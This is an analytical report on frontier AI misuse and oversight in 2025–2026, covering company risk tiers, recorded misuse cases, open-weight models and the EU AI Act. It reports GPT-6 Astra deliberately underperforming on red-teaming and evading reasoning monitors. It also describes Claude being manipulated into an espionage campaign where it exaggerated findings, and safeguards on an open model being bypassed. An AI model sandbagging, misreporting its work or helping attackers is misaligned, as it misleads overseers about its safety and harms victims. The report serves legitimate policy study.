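The main later finding was that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI discovered this in November, according to *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. This was not misuse either, but it could weaken the defences against misuse. If a company uses a model to search for jailbreaks and the model does not really try, the company will think its safeguards are stronger than they are.

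The system card contained some warning of this. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests could also end up in too low a tier. That cannot have happened with Astra's cyber rating, which is already Critical, the highest tier, but it could affect any lower rating, including Astra's in biology.

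### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

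Some news reports confused the release pause, which is mainly about misuse, with a separate decision Amodei announced at the same time to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

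By then, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted users. OpenAI had decided in September that its filters were good enough for Astra, but Anthropic did not think its own were adequate for its next models. Anthropic's unreleased models may be more dangerous, or its standard may be higher. Outsiders have no good way to tell which, because the companies do not use a common test of their filters. Amodei also did not specify in his explanation what result would end the pause.

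Amodei argues more broadly that one careful company can improve the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates and customers reward responsible practices, so competitors copy them. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first.

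Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that good practices can spread this way but considers Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, competitors who copied them would still be unsafe, and Anthropic would have helped speed up the race. He also thinks the company's record of giving up money for safety is mixed. Earlier in the month, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, which better misuse filters would not address.

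The announcement did not seem to worry investors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, although one day's trading so soon after the company went public is weak evidence of what the pause will cost.

### The limits of a company's own tier

A company can act on its own rules much faster than a government can pass or enforce a law. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and published it the next day, when few people outside the company could have known there was a problem. Its rules also applied to a model still in development. They were selective, too. When OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, it rated both High and gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6. This lighter treatment seems reasonable, since GPT-6 Sol had succeeded in at most 5.5 per cent of attempts on the recent flaws.

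But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside testers add some independence, but they depend on the company for access and time. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception, and AISI could not finish its tests of how well people can monitor the model.

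Astra is a fairly encouraging case because OpenAI rated the model Critical, when a company that wanted to avoid extra work could have rated it High. A sceptic could reply that a Critical rating is also good advertising for a product that finds security flaws. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would give a rating that kept one of its major products off the market for a year.

A company can also rewrite its promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing, as Axios reports, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. In November it held back releases and delayed training anyway. This was more cautious than its critics might have predicted after February, but nobody could have relied on it in advance.

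OpenAI's policy has an exception for the same problem. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain stricter than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but the exception still makes OpenAI's required level of caution depend partly on the least careful developer.

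Other developers do not have to use OpenAI's tiers. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had put in its "critical" cybersecurity risk category, although Axios described it as the first model of any kind to pose such a risk. OpenAI's scale does not cover other companies' models, such as Claude Mythos Preview. If another developer offers Astra's hacking ability without restrictions, attackers can use that model instead, while OpenAI's restrictions still hinder defenders who cannot get into Daybreak Blue.

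## The espionage campaign of 2025 and other recorded misuse

Tests before release measure what a model could do for an attacker. Outsiders learn about actual misuse mostly from the developers, who watch for it, ban the accounts they catch and publish some of the cases. The best-known case is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed two months later.

### The campaign

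According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The group got Claude to cooperate even though it had been trained to refuse such work.

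Human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one case, Claude worked on a company's database for two to six hours, and the operator needed five to 20 minutes to review the results.

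If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, each of them can handle five to ten times as much. That roughly matches the estimate of Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that such work would otherwise have taken about ten people. AI therefore mainly let the group attempt more attacks. Its methods were not new, and it relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers already use.

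Claude also made a lot of mistakes. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. By then some break-ins had succeeded, and banning Claude accounts could not remove the intruders from victims' networks. There were also signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

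### Doubts about the evidence

Investigators of a cyberattack usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, criticises Anthropic for publishing none. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that defenders could already detect the techniques in the report. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This may have helped those partners, but no one else can check most of Anthropic's account.

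Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but she pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is the model's share of the work. It does not measure uplift, because the group might have automated some of the same work with conventional scripts.

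The degree of autonomy is also open to question. Anthropic described the campaign as the first documented large cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Klein told CyberScoop that it was not fully automatic, and that people had done the hardest part, which was building the software framework that directed Claude. Anthropic's online summary also overstated the peak speed at first, giving it as thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, a rate at least a hundred times lower.

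Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state group with "high confidence". Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he had more evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose developer could watch them, when they could have built something in-house. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Later cases weaken her objection, because Anthropic has since caught Russian, Iranian and other Chinese state-linked users who took the same risk, often for routine work that would not have served as a signal to anyone.

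Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. He meant that Anthropic wanted rules that would favour it over its competitors. Meta had an interest too, since it gave away model weights that such rules might restrict. We can't tell from either company's interest whether the attack happened as described, and most of the critics questioned how important it was rather than whether it happened.

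The campaign probably needed a frontier model in 2025, because earlier models could not work through long tasks with so little help. That changed quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that criminals, activists and other states now work in much the same way, and that free software provides much of the framework that the Chinese group had to build.

### What most misuse looks like

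Most hackers use AI for less ambitious work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine per cent used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, as the espionage group had done.

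Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone for attackers it never noticed.

Fraud often involves more victims than hacking but less technical skill, and a much weaker model could do everything described in this paragraph. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas that talked to at least 25,000 users within two weeks. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned a scam operation in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and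 bogus police calls. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who wanted their messages to be more engaging and sound less foreign.

Influence campaigns, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, also appear regularly in the reports. They tend to produce a lot of text that hardly anyone reads. A French advertising company used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic found little sign of a real audience and rated the campaign's reach at two on a six-step scale. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic scored four on the same scale because it had a radio station.

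Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America and rated it at step five, the first campaign it had placed at that level. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. They also ran a fake research centre. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. The campaigns with the widest reach therefore owed that reach more to broadcasters and people than to a better model.

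In one of the most serious cases in Anthropic's report, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on the owners of phone numbers. Claude in effect replaced a team of software engineers. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on the agency's own computers with locally installed models.

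### Skilled groups and beginners

The recorded cases give some idea of whether AI mostly speeds up experts or also lets beginners do things they could not do before.

A Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard clearly belongs with the experts. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole a drone maker's complete software kit for a vision system. The group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild whatever they had caught. Spies have always replaced their tools after discovery, but this group did it so quickly that a new detection might hardly slow it down.

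Another group, based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and ran an automated search for software flaws, one part of which produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, but they were hardly novices. Both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

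The attacker most likely to have been a beginner is a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone, the activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, used a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and published a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name. Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI turns low-level activists into serious threats, but it does not establish what the activist could do before using AI. The case would be much less worrying if the activist already had years of programming experience.

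Attacks by criminals affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, are somewhat better evidence. The criminals often gave Claude a general goal and left it to figure out how a victim's systems worked, which they might not have understood themselves. In one attack they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

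Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Townsend (2026) reports a similar view from Google in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The cases are good evidence that one person can now run an operation that used to take a team. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helps beginners, because a threat report has no control group of similar people working without it. Most of the methods were also familiar, such as using stolen passwords, exploiting unpatched devices and sending deceptive emails.

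Google found a more novel attack in May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a criminal group that planned to use a zero-day exploit against many victims at once. Google believes it was the first such exploit attackers developed with AI. The criminals' mistakes probably interfered with their plan, and the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

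### Weapons

Weapons cases are rare in the reports, and most of the people involved are specialists. Anthropic describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists, and does not accuse any of the scientists of intending harm. It was concerned about what they were studying, their links to state or military institutions, and their efforts to hide their identity or location.

One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data and planning. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge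 could help someone make one more dangerous.

The scientists in both cases already had training, and some probably had access to laboratories and viruses, unlike the beginners whom the safety policies were first written to stop. A classifier that blocks recipes for known weapons does little to stop an expert whose work could lead to either a treatment or a weapon. Anthropic cites such cases as a reason for vetted access in biology.

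A group in northern Yemen came closer to a working weapon, using Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group already had hardware and expertise. Most companies' frontier policies cover a short list of dangers that does not include conventional weapons.

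### Which cases needed a frontier model

Nobody repeated these operations with a weaker model, so the last column below is a judgement based on the kind of work involved.

| Case | Users | Would a weaker model have served? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Skilled group | Probably not at the time |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Skilled group | For parts of the work |
| Attacks on political parties | One activist of unknown skill | Probably not |
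| Dating-app fraud | App studio | Yes |
| Influence campaigns | States and marketing firms | Yes |
| Bird flu research | Trained scientist | Yes, a weak model did the work |
| Rocket guidance | Weapons engineers | Unclear |
| Surveillance in Mali | Consultant | Perhaps, with more human work |

Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its Mythos-class models. This is encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and only approved users had access to Mythos. Many of the cases also involved Opus models that were at or near the frontier at the time.

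No published case comes near the scale that frontier AI laws are written for. American state laws and federal bills mainly address mass casualties or damage of about a billion dollars or more. One hacker in Anthropic's report hoped to make $1.5 million to $2.5 million from stolen data, at most one four-hundredth of a billion dollars. Some harms are hard to express in money. The Malian system could affect much of the country's population, and the ShinyHunters affiliates reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Definitions based on deaths and damage mostly leave out these losses of privacy and freedom.

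### What developers cannot see

A developer can monitor only its own service. Google does not think the criminals with the zero-day used its Gemini model, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Google could still find the case because it also investigates attacks on other companies, and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on that work as well as on misuse of Gemini. A developer that does not investigate such attacks would probably have missed the case.

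Attackers also split their work among different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages, so each developer may see only a part that looks innocent. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. The French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to run a month-long campaign, so the activity looked like the customers' own.

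The developer of a downloaded model has no log of its use. The Malian system used such a model, and a Chinese researcher who built software for suppressing air defences ran a local model alongside Claude. Anthropic knows about both cases only because they also involved Claude. Someone who used only a downloaded model would not appear in any developer's report unless the police or a victim found the evidence. As Saade points out, a careful attacker has good reason to avoid a service that monitors its users. The published record therefore probably overrepresents people who were careless or who needed the best models badly enough to take the risk.

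Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, which makes misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant, and any company might prefer not to describe an attack it missed. A count of banned accounts doesn't include the attackers who got away, and it doesn't measure how many of the banned users would have succeeded.

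### The absence of a catastrophe

So far, there is no publicly documented case of someone using a frontier model to help cause a catastrophe on the scale those laws address. This is evidence against the view that wide access to capable models would lead to disaster almost immediately. The recorded cases also suggest that most people who misuse AI want money, information or influence, which mass destruction would not bring them.

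The absence of a catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence about the newest models. Claude Mythos Preview appeared only eight months ago. Even if models of that class created a 50 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of eight months without one. Most people have also had access only to versions with safeguards, so those months provide little evidence about what would happen without them.

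How much harm the safeguards have prevented matters for policy. If hardly anyone wants to cause mass harm, developers could loosen them with little added risk, but if they have been stopping people, loosening them could be disastrous. There is some evidence that safeguards change what people do. The bird flu researcher had to use a weak model, and the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because Fable's safeguards got in the way. Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it thought had weaker protections. Safeguards on the best model thus limited the help both could get, but this benefit will shrink as the less protected models improve.

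## Open-weight models and how fast dangerous abilities spread

Open-weight models are the least protected, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. The best of them are only months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Oversight of frontier models can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably can't prevent it. How useful the delay is depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do in that time.

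### Why abilities spread

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to chips that deliver more computation per dollar and better methods that achieve more with the same computation. Training a program to correctly classify 93 per cent of the images in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

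AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and in image recognition the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months. If both rates held for a frontier model that cost $100 million to train, matching it would cost about $8 million after two years and about $600,000 after four. The actual rates for language models may differ, and a small team would also need good data and skilled engineers.

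As costs fall, more developers can afford a model with a given ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new ability first, and they have even better models by the time others catch up. They have also raised their spending faster than everyone else, which extends their lead.

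This is a good argument for concentrating oversight on a few companies, because a dangerous ability will usually appear first in one of their models, when hardly anyone else can reproduce it. But an ability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when a hundred developers have it, even if the leaders' newest models are far better. Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing the biggest developers helps with the most severe risks for a time.

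### Open release and distillation

Open release lets ordinary people obtain such a model as soon as one well-funded developer catches up and publishes its weights, without having to wait until they can afford to train one themselves. The delay therefore depends on the fastest developer willing to publish. In 2026 that has usually been a Chinese company, such as Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

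Running a published model can also be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The largest open models need more than a home computer, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

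Distillation is another short cut for developers who are behind. They put many questions to a stronger model, collect its answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. This saves them much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer went through. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a comparison of two models with 32 billion parameters each. The one trained on answers from R1, DeepSeek's leading model at the time, solved 73 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, while the one that learned by trial and error solved 47 per cent. Training a distilled model also takes far less computation than training its teacher, so the model may stay below a legal threshold for training compute.

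A developer can slow distillation by restricting access to its model and blocking suspicious accounts. Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills suggests that this can work. But in August 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview in hacking ability. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that skill Zhipu distilled from other companies' models and how much came from its own work.

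### Nobody can recall published weights

A developer that runs its own model can correct a mistake. Fable 5, for example, went out of service after a jailbreak in June and returned with a new classifier. AISI points out that a developer that publishes its model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.

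Z.ai took some precautions with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during that time. The journalists Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests and training to reject malicious tasks, but also report critics' reply that such measures are harder to enforce once others can alter the model.

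In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards on Anthropic's behalf and got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI does not, and AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

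Most of this evidence is about hacking, but SaferAI, a nonprofit, also gave GLM-5.2 dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their small models, is one of the few protections that can survive release.

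Open models also have benefits that a closed service can't match. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires the weights. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and Project Glasswing had left many of them out.

### How far behind open-weight models are

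For its July 2026 estimate, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking exercises. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

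Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put the best open-weight model in October about six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Some scores come from only a few tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general ability by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December the leading open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368.

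Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from when people stop the clock. Raschka gives Kimi's lag as 64 days when its weights came out and 93 days a month later, because a lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI's figure likewise includes about seven weeks after the release of GLM-5.3. The gaps are easier to compare if the clock stops when the weights come out:

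| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag at release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking exercises | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | 5 months |

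The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June for approved users only. By early November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well on three simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Kimi was therefore about two months behind in general ability and five in hacking. The ability to carry out a long attack may be harder to copy than the ability to answer ordinary questions, but the two figures also have different starting points. Raschka counts from the first public model with a given score, which leaves out models that only selected partners could use. He also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. This matters for oversight because, before a public launch, outsiders may not know what a model can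 do unless the developer tells them.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or tune their models to them, so public scores may overstate what open models can do. Press reports can make the gap look even smaller. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic work, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable than Opus 4.8 at hacking.

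Individual releases also vary a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. For planning, four to six months is a reasonable guess in cybersecurity, but there is much less evidence on biology.

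### The argument over marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked for evidence of marginal risk before governments restrict open models. They said analysts should also consider existing defences and how easily people could build new ones. They found that research on the dangers mostly fell short of this standard.

By this standard, another open model that can recognise flaws adds little, since AISLE's small models could already do that when someone showed them the right code. GLM-5.3 adds more, because it can build a complete attack without an expert's help. But if the evidence arrives after the weights are public, the developer can no longer act on it by withdrawing the model, though defenders can still use it.

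In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. He had expected more security incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk, and he pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. A wave of critical flaws then emerged in October, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely kept to his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

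His comparison leaves out the nearly five months that defenders had spent searching and repairing software with Mythos Preview and other models before GLM-5.3 arrived. An open release in April would have given attackers the same skill against software that nobody had yet checked this way. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 are therefore weak evidence of what an April release would have done, and may even mean that the delay worked. The October disclosures are also ambiguous, because defenders with better tools find and report more flaws too.

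Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most defences belong at the point of attack. A model that writes an email can't detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but a mail filter can check where the message came from and how many people received it. Such defences work whichever model the attacker used, and they don't require controlling the spread of AI. They are a good defence against fraud and many cyberattacks, but less reassuring when one failure could start an epidemic.

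In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner proposed treating the lag before frontier abilities become widely available as an "adaptation buffer". She argued that frontier models show what will soon be widespread, and that governments and companies should use the interval to prepare. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such abilities from malicious users.

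Others want developers to keep the weights private once a model is dangerous enough. Anderljung and colleagues asked for this in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues would give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models that can hack nearly as well as frontier models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from limits on open ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software and has the opposite interest, reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

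To slow the spread of dangerous abilities, any limit on open releases has to cover the developers who publish the best open models. By Raschka's figures, the leading American open model was 177 days behind the frontier in early December and the leading Chinese one was 93 days behind. A ban on American releases alone would have left the overall lag at 93 days. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing instead, the lag would have been no more than about six months. An American law could therefore deprive American researchers and companies of their own country's open models without giving defenders any extra time.

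### What three, six or twelve months would allow

Delaying public access to a dangerous ability has some value even if defenders do nothing with the extra time. The forecasting survey's medians imply that such an ability in biology could add 1,200 expected deaths a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would avert 300 expected deaths and a twelve-month delay 1,200. That gain comes only once for each new ability. If defenders also used the time to halve the danger, they would avert another 600 expected deaths in every later year.

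Companies with paid security staff can do a lot in three months, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Volunteer open-source maintainers are much slower. At their 2026 pace of about 23 patches a week, they would fix about 300 of the flaws in Anthropic's reports in three months, 600 in six and 1,200 in twelve. The twelve-month total is only about a quarter of November's backlog. Fixing the worst flaws first would reduce the danger faster than the backlog, but even a year would not be enough without more money or people.

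A six-month lag would also let more defenders use the restricted models. Anthropic took six months to expand access from Project Glasswing's invitation list to a wider verification programme. With a three-month lag, many small security teams would face attackers using an open model before they could apply for the closed one.

If open models trail the frontier by twelve months, that might be enough time to measure a danger in biology before it spreads. Even if a team were ready to start the day a new model came out, a study on the schedule of the 2025 laboratory trial would take about eight months from the first session to the published paper. An open model three or six months behind would already be public by then. A twelve-month lag would leave about four months to act on the results, for instance by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA, though a new law could easily take longer.

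Defenders also have to get their fixes to users quickly. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack six recent versions of Firefox through flaws that Mozilla had fixed in public but not yet on users' computers. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop. Software makers need to shorten this interval however far open models trail the frontier, because a head start of several months can't protect users during it.

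Defenders may find extra time harder to use in biology than in software. A strong model can find a software flaw before a weaker one exploits it, but Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. They want governments to respond early to abilities that favour attackers so strongly. They suggest controls on laboratory equipment and DNA orders, which could still stop someone who already has the knowledge.

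## The EU AI Act and its training compute threshold

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU as part of its business, even if the company is based elsewhere or the model is free. A Chinese developer that offers its weights for download in the EU therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI or Anthropic. Supplying a model only to selected customers also counts if some of them are in the EU, so a limited release like that of Claude Mythos Preview does not by itself exempt a model from the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

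Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act identifies models with systemic risk mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

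### Basic and additional duties

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test, under which a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A chess program or a weather model does not qualify, however much computation its training took, because it does only one kind of work. The same reasoning would exclude most specialised biology tools, including any dangerous ones. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

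Providers of all these models must document how they trained and tested them, and give useful information to companies that build products on the models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representation duties unless they pose systemic risk. These rules help customers and copyright holders but would do little to prevent misuse.

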